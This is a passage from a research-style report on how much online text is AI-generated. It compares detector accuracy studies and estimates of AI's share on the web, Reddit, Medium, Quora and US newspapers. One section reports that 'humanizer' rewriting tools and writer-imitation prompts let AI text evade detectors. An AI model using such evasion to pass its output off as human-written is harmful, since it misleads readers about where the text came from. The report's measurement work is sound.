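*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) reports one of the most thorough independent tests of AI-text detectors. The test used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, novels, blogs and reviews, and matching passages from each of four language models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the detector versions available in June 2026 on passages by 99 human writers and three newer models: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It gave the models either a short, plain request or five passages by one of those writers to imitate.

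| Test | Error | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, human passages, by genre | Wrongly flagged | 0–0.8% | 0–2.4% | 0–2.2% |
| Jabarian and Imas, AI passages, by genre and model | Missed | 0–2% | 0–7% | 0–4.5% |
| Epoch AI, human passages | Wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Epoch AI, AI passages from a plain request | Missed | 0% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Epoch AI, AI passages imitating a writer | Missed | 10% | 11% | 18% |
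| Epoch AI, imitations of scientific writing only | Missed | 25% | 24% | 29% |

The figures from Jabarian and Imas somewhat overstate the detectors' accuracy, because they set each detector's threshold for each genre to whatever worked best on the passages being tested. With a single threshold of 0.5, Pangram still flagged no human passages and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI passages, depending on which model wrote them. Originality.ai missed 37% of the passages written by Claude Opus 4.

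Epoch AI's results suggest that newer models are still easy to detect when people use them in the ordinary way. Imitation is harder to detect, and hardest in science, where Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 passages. Someone producing a thousand articles a week may well not bother with imitation, but a careful author might.

In Jabarian and Imas' test, Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of human passages under 50 words, depending on the genre. At this length, GPTZero missed 12% of the Amazon reviews written by Claude Opus 4, and Pangram missed 1.5%. Originality.ai gave no score for some of the passages. These results are better than one might expect for so little text, but they come from only 160 human passages.

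**Edited texts.** Detectors are better at detecting AI editing than at distinguishing it from AI writing. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) ran Open Pangram on texts that a Llama model had edited. The detector rated 5.0% of them human, 54.6% edited and 40.4% AI-generated. Visokay and colleagues found that Binoculars flagged 34% of essays and scientific texts that people had co-written with a language model, while Open Pangram flagged 94%.

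**Disguised texts.** "Humanizer" programs rewrite AI text to evade detectors. When Jabarian and Imas ran their AI passages through one called StealthGPT, GPTZero missed around half or more in most genres, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones. eSchool News' *Study AI detection software varies in effectiveness* (2025) describes a similar gap in another test, where GPTZero caught only 46.7% in the hardest round.

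**Non-native writers.** Early detectors often flagged people writing in a second language, perhaps because simpler wording is more predictable. Emi and Spero report that Pangram flagged none of 91 essays from an English-language exam, none of 3,907 essays by school pupils learning English, and 0.09% of 5,600 essays by Asian university students. But the company ran these tests itself and had included writing by English learners in the training data. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a paper on a newer detector, still warns of false positives for non-native speakers, speakers of minority dialects and people with unusual styles. Old web pages include plenty of writing by all these groups, so the overall false positive rate measured on those pages already includes these errors, though comparisons between countries could still mislead.

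### Whether a share can be right when single verdicts are wrong

Some critics think detection cannot work even in principle, a view that *VietBinoculars* (2025) traces to a 2020 argument by Varshney and colleagues. Language models learn to reproduce human writing, and the better they do this, the less difference a detector can find. Similarly, The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* reports that the Guild, after testing several detectors, said there may be little to distinguish a skilled writer from a machine that has learned to imitate one. OpenAI withdrew its detector in 2023 because it was inaccurate.

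*Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) argues that a detector can do very well on a test collection and still be a poor guide to where a particular text came from. When a detector reports that a document is 80% AI, that number is the program's output, and nobody has independently established that AI wrote 80% of it.

The consequences for individuals can be serious. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review, days after announcing the award, because a journalist had reported that a detector flagged nearly all of the story as AI-generated. The author denies using AI. Visokay and colleagues, who describe the case, knew of no outcome to the review when they wrote. A false-positive rate measured on thousands of other texts can't show who wrote this story. Emi and Spero themselves advise against using Pangram as the sole judge of academic cheating.

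A detector can be much less accurate when it is used to estimate the share of AI text than when it is used to judge individual pages. In the worked example with a 4.5% false-positive rate, 41 of the 100 flagged pages were written by humans. Accusing their writers of using AI would be indefensible, yet the estimate of 8.1% is correct. Researchers can correct for frequent errors as long as they know how common those errors are in the material they are studying.

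Bestvater and colleagues ran 62,370 pages through two detectors, Open Pangram and the commercial Pangram 3.3, which agreed on 96% of them. Because most pages are human-written, detectors flag few of them, and two detectors that each flagged 5% of pages at random would agree on about 90%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The detectors often disagreed about which pages to flag, but the overall shares they gave were reasonably close.

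This reply works only as long as the error rates are accurate. If the critics are right, sensitivity will fall as models improve, and researchers who keep using sensitivities measured on 2023 models will underestimate how much AI text there is. For now, Epoch AI's results count against the claim that detection is impossible, at least for text that nobody has tried to disguise.

### How much depends on one company

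All the web-wide estimates that Search Engine Journal compared rely on Pangram in some form, though Graphite also used two other companies' detectors, so they would share any blind spot Pangram has. Bestvater and colleagues' check doesn't rule this out, because both of their detectors came from Pangram. Visokay and colleagues measured how much the mistakes of related detectors overlap. On RAID, Pangram 4 missed 36% of the texts that Open Pangram had missed, but only 4% of those Open Pangram had caught. They left Pangram 4 out of their model because including it would have counted much of the same evidence twice.

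Pangram also has a commercial interest in the results, because it benefits when people believe that AI text is everywhere and that its detector can find it. Pangram's blog post *Yes, AI detection can be accurate* cites Jabarian and Imas' study, whose authors declare no conflict of interest. Visokay and colleagues received free use of the detector, though they say the company had no influence on their decisions.

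Some prevalence figures come from detection companies. Emi and Spero of Pangram co-wrote a 2026 audit of AI use in American newspapers, and the 63% figure for religion books also came from a detection company. These figures may well be right, and independent tests support Pangram's low false-positive rate on ordinary prose. But a vendor's figure deserves more trust when the vendor also reports how often the same detector, with the same settings, flags books or articles of the same kind from before ChatGPT.

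## Measuring the open web: why estimates run from 10% to 50%

Four studies have estimated how much of the open web (pages anyone can reach without logging in or paying) is AI text. Their headline figures are 10%, 24%, 35% and 50%. Most of the spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted, but those differences don't easily explain the whole gap between two of the studies.

### The four studies

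Graphite published the highest figure in May 2026. It analyzed 55,400 English-language articles from Common Crawl, dated between January 2020 and March 2026, and used its own software to exclude pages that weren't articles or lists. The share of new articles that were mostly AI text was 35.9% a year after ChatGPT's release and 48% after two years. It was 49.6% in the first quarter of 2025, 50.9% in the last quarter of that year and 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) therefore reported that growth had stalled.

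The sample is too small to show whether AI or people write more of the articles. About 15,700 of the articles are older than ChatGPT, which leaves roughly 3,000 for each quarter since. With 3,000 articles, chance can shift the result by nearly two points either way. An earlier Graphite study, which used 65,000 pages and a different detector, found that AI briefly wrote more than people did in November 2024, according to Axios. The new study puts AI's share at 48% around the same time. The evidence that AI writes about half of these articles is much stronger than the evidence that either AI or people write more.

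In a study published in April 2026, Dolezal and colleagues aimed to sample 10,000 pages for each month from August 2022 to May 2025, drawn from pages the Internet Archive had just saved for the first time. They tested the English pages with Pangram v3, a commercial detector. AI-generated and AI-assisted text rose from about zero before ChatGPT to about 35% of new sites in the first half of 2025.

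Bestvater and colleagues at the Pew Research Center drew 10,000 English-language pages at random from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. Pew's figures of 10% for all pages and 35% for dated pages published since ChatGPT come from the last snapshot. Since at most 15% of pages carry a date, the 35% figure is based on at most 1,500 pages.

Visokay and colleagues published the largest study in October 2026. They scored 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, the last from August 2026. For each snapshot, they sorted domains into six tiers by how well other domains link to them. They took all of the roughly 900 domains in the top tier and a random sample from each of the others, then drew pages at random within each domain. They weighted the results to match the number of pages in each tier. After correcting for the detectors' errors,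 they estimated that 23.6% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. For English pages alone, the figure was 32.8%.

| Study | What the figure covers | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Graphite | English articles published in early 2026 | 49.9% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English-language sites first archived in early 2025 | about 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Dated English pages published since November 2022 | 35% |
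| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages in July 2026 | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | All English-only pages with enough text, August 2026 | 32.8% |
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with enough text, any language, August 2026 | 23.6% |

### New pages and old pages

Bestvater and colleagues calculated both figures from the same pages, using the same detector and threshold. Leaving out the older and undated pages raises the AI share from 10% to 35%, which closes 25 of the 40 points between Pew's headline figure and Graphite's. Search Engine Journal attributes most of that gap to the samples, noting that Pew scored forums, homepages and category pages as well as articles. The two explanations overlap, because articles and blog posts probably carry dates more often than homepages do, so keeping only dated pages changes the mix of page types as well as their age.

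The remaining 15 points shrink further once both figures cover the same period. Graphite's 49.9% covers three months of 2026, while Pew's 35% goes back to November 2022. To put Graphite's results on Pew's footing, suppose its AI share rose in a straight line from zero to 35.9% in the first year and to 48% in the second, and then stayed at 50% for the 16 months to March 2026. If the number of articles was the same every month, the average over the whole period is

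(12 × 18% + 12 × 42% + 16 × 50%) / 40 = 38%.

That is close to Pew's 35%, even though Pew used a different detector rule and didn't restrict its sample to articles.

By the same reasoning, Pew's estimate of 35% matches Dolezal and colleagues' partly by coincidence, although Pew cites the match as support for its result. Dolezal and colleagues' figure is for sites that were new in early 2025, while Pew's is an average over nearly four years. If the AI share of new pages rose during that time, Pew's figure for early 2025 alone would probably be higher than 35%.

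Visokay and colleagues' 32.8% is a share of all English pages, including old ones, so it isn't directly comparable with these results, though it also appears to agree with them. If AI's share is 35% among pages published since ChatGPT and 32.8% overall, those newer pages must make up 94% of the total. Even if AI's share of newer pages is 50%, they must make up about two-thirds of the total. The same calculation with Pew's two figures put newer pages at only about 29%.

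### Articles, AI rules and detector errors

Graphite's 50% and Dolezal and colleagues' 35% both describe new material from early 2025, so the age of the material can't explain the gap. Page type probably explains some of it, because Dolezal and colleagues accepted any page with a paragraph of at least 100 words, including pages such as club homepages that seldom need new text. They also took only one page per site, so a content farm with 10,000 articles counts once in their sample but can appear many times in Graphite's. Nobody has measured how much each of these differences contributes.

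Differences in the rule for classifying a page as AI-generated can't explain the pattern, because Graphite has the strictest rule and the highest result. A looser rule would raise its figure further.

Detector errors make little difference to Graphite's result either, at least on its own tests. Its three detectors wrongly flagged 1.4% to 1.8% of the articles from before ChatGPT. To measure how much AI text they miss, Graphite had three recent models write 2,000 articles each from short summaries of real ones. The detectors missed 0.07% to 1.97% on average. With those rates, the correction formula lowers the estimate from 49.9% to 49.6%. However, Graphite says it didn't test AI drafts that people had revised. If editing lets a fifth of the AI articles escape detection, the true share is about 62%.

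### Same detector, same archive, three times the result

The disagreement between Bestvater et al. and Visokay et al. is harder to explain. Both teams ran Open Pangram on English pages that Common Crawl saved in the summer of 2026, but one got 10% and the other 32.8%.

Pew reports the share of pages flagged as AI-generated without correcting for the detector's errors. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written pages and catches 72% of AI-generated ones, the sensitivity Visokay and colleagues measured on one test collection, Pew's figure rises to about 13%. In a test that Pangram published, the open model caught 94% of 7,942 AI texts, and at that rate Pew's figure would stay at about 10%.

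The same check works in reverse. To yield a corrected estimate of 32.8%, Open Pangram must have flagged roughly 26% of Visokay and colleagues' English pages if its sensitivity was 72%, or about 33% if it was 93%, which is roughly what their fitted model implies. The two teams' results therefore differed by a factor of about three before any correction.

**Minimum length.** Pew reports no minimum, while Visokay and colleagues kept only the 58% of captured pages with enough text. If the same share of English pages passed, and the excluded pages contain no AI text, their estimate of 32.8% falls to 19% of all English pages. This is the largest single explanation available for the gap, and it is plausible because AI text was about half as common on pages of 50 to 149 words as on pages of 300 or more.

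It still isn't enough to bring 32.8% down to 10%, which would require about 70% of English pages to be too short. Visokay and colleagues estimate that Open Pangram would flag 13% to 19% of all English captures. That whole range is above Pew's 10%, although they write that it "brackets" Pew's figure.

Studies differ in how much of each page they test. Visokay and colleagues used a program that tries to keep only the main text. Bestvater and colleagues used Common Crawl's plain-text version of the page, which normally also includes menus, links and cookie notices. If a page had a 300-word AI-written post and 500 words of this other text, their detector would normally have received all 800 words. Pangram trained the open model on news, stories, reviews and educational pages, which don't look much like menus. The training passages were also at most 1,024 tokens long, or roughly 750 English words.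 If Pew's software cut longer pages at that point, the detector may often have received the menu but not the end of the post.

Two results count against this explanation. Pew ran some of the same text through the commercial Pangram 3.3 and got similar totals. And when Dolezal and colleagues wrapped AI text in a web page's code, its Pangram v3 scores didn't change. But their test didn't add several hundred words by somebody else or include the open model, so the explanation remains possible.

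**Score threshold.** Pew's threshold flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. Visokay and colleagues' threshold flagged about 3% of older English-only pages, with each tier weighted by its number of pages. Their procedure therefore flags pages more readily, and probably catches some lightly edited ones that Pew's doesn't. Such pages may be rare, though, since Pangram detected AI-assisted text in only 1.9% of Graphite's articles.

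**Weighting.** Visokay and colleagues oversampled well-linked sites, which have the least AI text, so a mistake in the weights would most likely have lowered the estimate. Even the best-linked tier has an AI share of 11.6%, so no weighting of the tiers could produce Pew's figure of 10% for the whole English-language web.

**Pages in two languages.** Pew doesn't explain how it treated pages that mix English with another language. Visokay and colleagues put the AI share of those pages at 20.2%. Counting them as English would lower the 32.8% figure to about 28%, or to 16% after the adjustment for short pages.

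Together, these adjustments lower Visokay and colleagues' estimate to between 16% and 19%, compared with 10% to 13% for Pew, a gap of roughly three to nine points. Menus and thresholds might explain the gap, but nobody has shown that they do. Visokay and colleagues plan to release their page texts and scores, which should make it fairly easy for anyone to check by applying Pew's threshold to them. Until then, it is sensible to quote each result with its denominator: about a tenth of all the English pages a crawler saves, and perhaps a third of those with a fair amount of writing on them.

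### Whether AI's share is still growing

Graphite found that AI's share of new articles has been flat since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues found that its share of all pages has grown faster since then, by 8.1 percentage points a year compared with 4.6 over the previous two years. When AI's share of new pages is flat, its share of all pages can still rise, as the earlier example of a small web showed, but it is less obvious that the rise can speed up.

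Suppose people write every page on a small web, and that each year new pages, half of them AI, replace a random quarter of the total. AI's share rises by 12.5 points in the first year, 9.4 in the second and 7.0 in the third. Growth slows because more and more of the pages that disappear are themselves AI. In general,

yearly rise = *r* × (*a* − *s*),

where *r* is the fraction of pages replaced each year, *a* is the AI share of the new pages and *s* is the AI share of all pages.

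We can apply the formula to the English figures using rough averages. Between February 2023 and January 2025, AI's share of Graphite's new articles averaged about 34%, while its share of all English-only pages averaged about 9% and rose by 6.7 points a year. Dividing that rise by the 25-point gap between the two shares gives the percentage of pages that would have to be new each year, which is 27%. From January 2025 to August 2026, the averages were about 50% and 24%, and the rise was 10.8 points a year, which requires 42% (10.8 / 26). So if Graphite's articles were typical of all new pages, the share of pages that were new each year would have had to be about one and a half times as high in the later period.

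That could have happened, since AI makes publishing cheaper. But there are other ways to reconcile the two results. AI text may have levelled off in articles while still spreading to product pages, business sites and other pages that Graphite excludes. Site owners may be using chatbots to rewrite old pages, which adds AI text to the total without adding new articles. Light AI editing may be growing too, and Graphite wouldn't count most of it. Graphite suspects that publishers held back because AI articles do poorly in search results, which would affect articles more than a page such as a plumber's list of services.

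The acceleration could also be an error. Open Pangram may have started to flag more human writing, or changes in Common Crawl's crawling policy may have altered the mix of pages. But the growth rate also doubled in Pew's results, which used a different sample, different text and no statistical model. On .com sites, the share that Bestvater and colleagues flagged rose by about 1.9 points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, then by 3.9 points in the following year. Pew used the same detector, though, so its results don't rule out that the detector started to flag more human writing.

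Without using a detector, Bestvater and colleagues also counted some marks of AI style on pages published since ChatGPT's release. Em dashes rose from 6.3 per 10,000 words in early 2025 to 11.2 a year later. Over the same year, words such as "delve" and "tapestry" barely moved, from 24.8 to 26.0, after doubling by early 2024. The dashes suggest continued growth in AI text and the vocabulary suggests a plateau, but either trend could reflect a change in how newer models write.

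AI's share of all pages is very probably still rising, because both studies that measure it find a rise, and it would rise even if AI's share of new pages stayed flat. It is likely rising faster than before, but this is less certain.

### Small sites, .com addresses and English

AI text is most common on sites that few others link to. In August 2026, Visokay and colleagues estimated an AI share of 27.5% for the least-linked 90% of domains and 11.6% for the best-linked tier. The best-linked domains include WordPress.org, Yahoo, the Internet Archive and the European Union, while the least-linked include those of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a Louisville dog-walking service and a pizza restaurant. Adjusting for differences in language, type of address and page length hardly changes these estimates (26.7% and 11.1%).

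The two least-linked tiers contain 99% of domains and 70.5% of pages, and they account for nearly four-fifths of the rise in AI text since December 2021. If AI text had grown equally everywhere, they would have accounted for about seven-tenths. Their AI share rose by 24 points, but the share on the better-known sites in the other tiers also rose by 16 points.

The concentration on small sites doesn't show that content farms are responsible either. Domains in these tiers typically have between 9 and 28 pages in a snapshot, which is normal for a local business but very small for a content farm. The total includes both spam and pages such as a hairdresser's chatbot-written description of her services, and the study doesn't separate them.

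The type of address matters even more. Visokay and colleagues put the AI share at 29.5% on .com, 14.6% on .org, 6.1% on .edu and 5.8% on .gov. In Pew's 2026 samples, Bestvater and colleagues found 9.4%, 4.6%, 1.0% and 0.8% respectively. In both studies, .com has the highest share, and .edu and .gov have far lower ones. The threefold gap between the studies also appears within .com and .org, so a different mix of addresses can't explain it.

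Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI's share on .gov more than doubled from 2.5% in early 2024, while Pew's figure fell from 1.4% to 0.8% over roughly the same period. Neither result is strong. Pew's 0.8% is about five pages out of 669. Open Pangram wrongly flagged 3.4% of old English .gov pages, so Visokay and colleagues' estimate depends heavily on their correction for such errors.

The AI share was 32.8% for English-only pages and 17.0% for pages with no English. In February 2023 the two shares had differed by only 0.6 points. Some of the gap may come from the detector, Pangram's *editlens_Llama-3.2-3B*. Its Hugging Face page lists English as the model's only language, and more than half of the non-English pages are in languages for which Visokay and colleagues had no test texts. Their non-English estimate ranged from 13.3% to 18.4% under different assumptions about how the detector's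 accuracy had changed, and reached 22.3% when they assumed no change. The English estimate stayed near 33% throughout. The English share was higher under every assumption, so the gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

### Accuracy, sameness and tone

Dolezal and colleagues also studied how AI text has affected the web. They surveyed 853 US adults on six common complaints, then checked whether each problem had grown worse in months when AI's share of new sites was higher.

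| Complaint | Adults who agreed | Correlation with AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Writing styles are becoming uniform | 83.0% | 0.24, not significant |
| False information is more frequent | 75.1% | −0.19, not significant |
| Writing is artificially cheerful | 72.0% | 0.56, significant |
| Articles link to fewer sources | 69.9% | −0.12, not significant |
| The range of ideas is shrinking | 60.9% | 0.47, significant |
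| Texts are longer but contain less | 60.7% | −0.02, not significant |

(The percentages reported for false information add up to 110%, so at least one of them must be wrong.)

The web data supported the public's complaints about tone and ideas. Sites with AI text scored about twice as high as other sites on a measure of positive sentiment, and their content was 33% more alike than that of other sites. The data did not support the complaints about uniform style and false information, which the public was most confident about. People who seldom used AI were more likely to believe in the harms than frequent users.

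The accuracy result is much weaker than it may look. Fifty people each checked up to five claims from each of five articles, for a total of at most 1,250 checks, or about 38 for each month. With so few checks, the monthly error rate would vary even if accuracy hadn't changed, and a real decline could easily go unnoticed. The style test compared three-letter sequences, which is a crude way to detect a uniform voice. So Dolezal and colleagues didn't find these harms, but they didn't show that the public is wrong either.

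The positive results also need caution. Anything that increased steadily between 2022 and 2025 would correlate with AI's share of new sites. The comparison of tone also doesn't control for subject. Businesses describe themselves cheerfully with or without a chatbot, so if they use chatbots more often than other people do, AI text will look cheerful partly because of its subject.

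## Measuring blogs, discussion sites, newspapers and Wikipedia

Averages for the whole web hide large differences between platforms. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested posts on the blogging site Medium, the question-and-answer site Quora and the discussion site Reddit for AI-generated text. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) studied Reddit in more detail. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) audited newspapers, and *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff) tested new Wikipedia articles.

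| Platform | Items tested | Period | Detector | Flagged as AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Articles | October 2024 | OSM-Det | 37.0% |
| Quora | Answers | September–October 2024 | OSM-Det | about 20% |
| Reddit | Comments | July 2024 | OSM-Det | 2.5% |
| US newspapers | Online articles | June–September 2025 | Pangram | 9.1% |
| Three national newspapers | Opinion pieces | January–September 2025 | Pangram | 3.4% |
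| English Wikipedia | New articles of 100 words or more | August 2024 | GPTZero | 5.4% |

These figures are all shares of new items, and even the most recent is over a year old. They may be less outdated than that suggests, because Graphite found that AI's share of new web articles has barely changed since early 2025. But Graphite didn't report on these platforms separately, so the figures are best quoted with their dates.

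### Medium and Quora

Sun and colleagues collected about 1.17 million Medium articles and 245,000 Quora answers posted between January 2022 and October 2024. They compared 14 detectors and chose OSM-Det, a classifier they had trained themselves. Its training examples came from 12 language models and included human posts that a model had polished. The 37% for Medium therefore includes articles that a person wrote and a chatbot polished, as well as those a chatbot wrote. OSM-Det wrongly flagged only 1.8% of human-written Medium articles, so false positives explain little of that figure. The error rate for human-written Quora answers was 1.4%.

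On Medium, the flagged share stayed near 1.8% until ChatGPT's release. It reached 10.2% in December 2022 and 30.2% by July 2023, then rose much more slowly. Quora's share climbed just as fast, to a peak of 39.0% in August 2023, but had dropped to about 20% by the autumn of 2024, before the paper appeared. The paper's abstract mentions Quora's rise to that peak but not the later drop, and La Cava and colleagues cite the paper as finding roughly 40% on both platforms.

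It isn't clear why Quora's share fell. Sun and colleagues suggest that Poe, the chatbot service Quora launched in 2023, encouraged people to post AI answers until they found it wasn't good enough. Or people may have switched to newer models that the detector misses. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), for example, Pangram missed 6.5% of the scientific abstracts rewritten by GPT-5 but 79.8% of those rewritten by Muse-Glimmer. However, OSM-Det's figure for Medium rose while its figure for Quora fell, so a weakening detector is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Before testing, Sun and colleagues also discarded 45% of the Quora answers they had collected and 17% of the Medium articles, so the Quora figures describe only a little over half of the answers.

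Medium readers responded less to the articles that OSM-Det flagged. In a sample of 16,600 articles, half flagged, the flagged ones averaged 69 "claps" (Medium's version of likes) and the others 128. Established writers get more claps and use less AI, but that explains only a small part of the gap. Among writers with up to 1,000 followers, flagged articles averaged 49 claps and the others 79. Among those with more than 5,000, the averages were 127 and 212. If the overall averages held in October 2024, the 37% of articles that OSM-Det flagged received about 24% of the claps.

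The study covered neither Substack nor LinkedIn, and Medium's share is a poor substitute for theirs because it varied widely even within Medium. Of the nine subjects compared, technology and software development had the highest shares. The researchers also looked at 1,000 authors who had at least ten articles and at least one flagged. Among those with 1,000 followers or fewer, the average author had 54% of their articles flagged. The sample excluded authors with no flagged articles, so this figure isn't an estimate for all small authors.

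### Reddit

Sun and colleagues' figure for Reddit is low, and more than half of it is probably error. OSM-Det flagged 2.45% of comments in July 2024, but it had already been flagging about 1.3% before ChatGPT existed. If it catches 98% of AI comments, roughly its accuracy in testing, the correction formula gives

(2.45 − 1.3) / (98 − 1.3) = 1.2%.

The same correction barely changes the figure for Medium, so the gap between the two platforms grows from 15-fold to about 30-fold. A small check by Brooks and colleagues also found little sign of AI text on Reddit. They ran GPTZero on 3,000 comments from 2024, all at least 100 words long and from political forums, and fewer than 1% scored above 0.5.

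La Cava and colleagues analysed comments posted from January 2022 to December 2024 in 51 large subreddits, Reddit's topic-based communities. They used Fast-DetectGPT, which compares how probable a text's wording is with how probable slightly altered versions would be. To limit false accusations, they kept only comments of at least 250 tokens (a bit under 200 words), which left 9.0 million of 38.1 million. They then flagged only those that the detector rated at least 99% likely to be AI-generated.

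| Type of subreddit | Share of the comments tested | Share of the flagged comments | Highest monthly AI share in one subreddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 18.1% | 29.8% | 6.3% (r/askscience, July 2023) |
| Social support | 50.3% | 26.7% | 7.7% (r/malefashionadvice, July 2023) |
| Discussion | 16.1% | 20.8% | 1.3% (r/politics, September 2023) |
| Identity | 6.8% | 17.8% | 8.5% (r/teenagers, February 2023) |
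| Chit-chat | 8.7% | 4.8% | 3.1% (r/funny, May 2023) |

The 30% in the third column means that 30% of all flagged comments were in information-seeking subreddits, not that AI wrote 30% of the comments there.

The paper gives no overall AI share, but we can estimate an upper limit from these numbers. Discussion subreddits had 20.8% of the flagged comments and 16.1% of all comments, so their AI share was about 1.3 times the overall share. Since no discussion subreddit exceeded 1.3% in any month, the overall share must have been below about 1%. This count uses a strict 99% threshold, and lowering it to 95% doubles the count. With either threshold, the share is close to the corrected figure from Sun and colleagues, which came from a different kind of detector.

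AI text was more common in subreddits for technical knowledge, as the abstract says. The abstract also describes it as more common in social support subreddits, but the counts show that these had only about half the average share. AI use was fairly consistent in some of them, such as r/GetMotivated, but r/SuicideWatch and r/mentalhealth, the forums for the most sensitive subjects, had hardly any.

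The highest peak, in r/teenagers, may not be AI text. The detector was already flagging comments there before ChatGPT came out. The researchers read those comments, found repetitive text without punctuation, and attributed it to early text generators. A simpler explanation is that teenagers were typing the same thing over and over, which this kind of detector would score as highly predictable.

Flagged comments were longer than the others (335 words against 264 in information-seeking subreddits, and 419 against 253 in discussion ones) and more repetitive. In most types of subreddit, they expressed more admiration and sympathy and referred less to shared experience. In debates, they were less confrontational. About 2% of active users posted all the flagged comments, and typically about a fifth of what those users wrote was flagged.

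The researchers compared votes on flagged and unflagged comments within the same subreddit and month, wherever there were at least 50 of each. In 76 of 102 comparisons they found no consistent difference. In 25 of the other 26, the flagged comments scored higher. Ten of those 25 were in r/relationship_advice, where a randomly chosen flagged comment scored higher than a randomly chosen unflagged one about 28 percentage points more often than it scored lower. Seven more were in r/teenagers, beginning in April 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT can't explain all seven.

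The comparison doesn't adjust for length, and longer comments may collect more votes, so it doesn't establish that Reddit users prefer AI comments. For submissions, the posts that start a thread, most of the significant differences favoured posts that weren't flagged as AI. Flagged submissions did worse in r/CryptoCurrency and r/writing but better in r/AITAH, where people ask strangers to judge their behaviour.

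### Why the platforms differ so much

Neither post length nor detector error can account for the gap between Reddit and Medium or Quora. Length is the most obvious explanation, because a chatbot saves a blogger hours but saves someone writing two sentences on Reddit very little time, and detectors are less reliable on short texts. But La Cava and colleagues tested only long comments and still found a very low share of AI text. Sun and colleagues also tracked words that language models overuse, and these became more common on Medium and Quora but not on Reddit.

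Money probably affects how much people use AI to write. Medium shares subscription revenue with its writers, and an article there can also advertise a business or build a reputation. Most people who comment on Reddit earn nothing from it and want to express their own opinion. GPTZero flagged as many as 20% of the press releases that United Nations country teams published in 2024, up from 1.6% in 2022, at the same threshold that flagged fewer than 1% of Reddit comments. People who write press releases are paid to write for an institution and have little reason to protect a personal voice. Brooks and colleagues point out that some of the rise may reflect translation into English.

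Reddit's moderators and administrators introduced rules on AI content soon after ChatGPT appeared, according to research that La Cava and colleagues cite. If moderators removed many AI comments, researchers would have found a smaller share than people posted. Nobody has compared similar subreddits with and without such rules, so their effect is unknown. Downvoting looks like a weak deterrent, at least for comments, since those flagged as AI-generated usually did as well as human ones.

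### American newspapers

Russell and colleagues collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between 15 June and 15 September 2025. Pangram labelled 5.2% of them AI-generated and another 4.0% a mix of human and AI passages. The total, about 9%, is far below the 50% that Graphite found among new web articles in the same year.

The figure looks reliable as a measure of how many articles detectors flag. To check for false positives, the researchers ran Pangram on 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, and it flagged five. At that rate, about 170 of the 17,059 flagged news articles would be mistakes. The researchers also compared Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 articles. GPTZero gave the same label to 98.4% of the articles Pangram labeled human, but to only 78.4% of those it labeled AI. If those rates held for the whole sample, including mixed articles, GPTZero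 would flag about 8.6% of it, nearly the same share as Pangram. Neither check measures how much AI text both detectors miss.

AI use was more common at smaller papers. Pangram flagged 1.7% of articles at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at the rest, though the researchers could match only about half the sample to circulation figures. The rate varied even more by owner. It was over 15% at papers owned by Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, and under 1% at those owned by Hearst. Weather had the highest rate of any subject, at 27.7%, partly because Advance Publications uses AI, and discloses it, for most of its weather reports. Crime (5.2%) and war (4.3%) had some of the lowest rates.

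Pangram flagged 31.0% of articles in languages other than English, mostly Spanish, and 8.0% of those in English. On the web as a whole, by contrast, Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English. Machine translation probably didn't inflate the 31%. Russell and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4.1 translate 300 articles into 12 languages, and Pangram's AI scores fell on average. Translation may even have hidden some AI text, if a chatbot's translation of a human article counts as AI text.

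**Opinion pages.** At the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, the share of opinion pieces with detected AI use grew from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025. In the summer of 2025 it was 4.6%, compared with 0.7% for the same papers' other articles. Most of the flagged pieces mixed human and AI text. Guest writers such as politicians, executives and scientists wrote most of them, and regular columnists wrote almost none. Ruberry (2026), in *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram*, reported that people credit Pangram with exposing AI use at the *Times* and the *Journal*, but those are individual cases and don't change the estimated share.

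**Accuracy.** Russell and colleagues checked 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 it had labelled human. They found at least one fabricated or false claim, such as an invented quotation or wrong statistic, in 41 of the AI-labelled articles and five of the human-labelled ones. Dolezal and colleagues found no link between AI text and accuracy in monthly averages, but comparing articles directly is a much stronger test. The comparison still doesn't prove that AI caused all the errors, because newspapers that publish unedited AI text may also be careless in other ways.

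Newspapers seldom tell readers when they use AI. The researchers took one flagged article from each of 200 newspapers and found that 193 of the articles didn't mention AI. Of the 200 papers, 186 had no public policy on AI, 12 allowed it under conditions and two banned it. Both papers that banned it still had a flagged article, although any one flag could be wrong.

### Wikipedia

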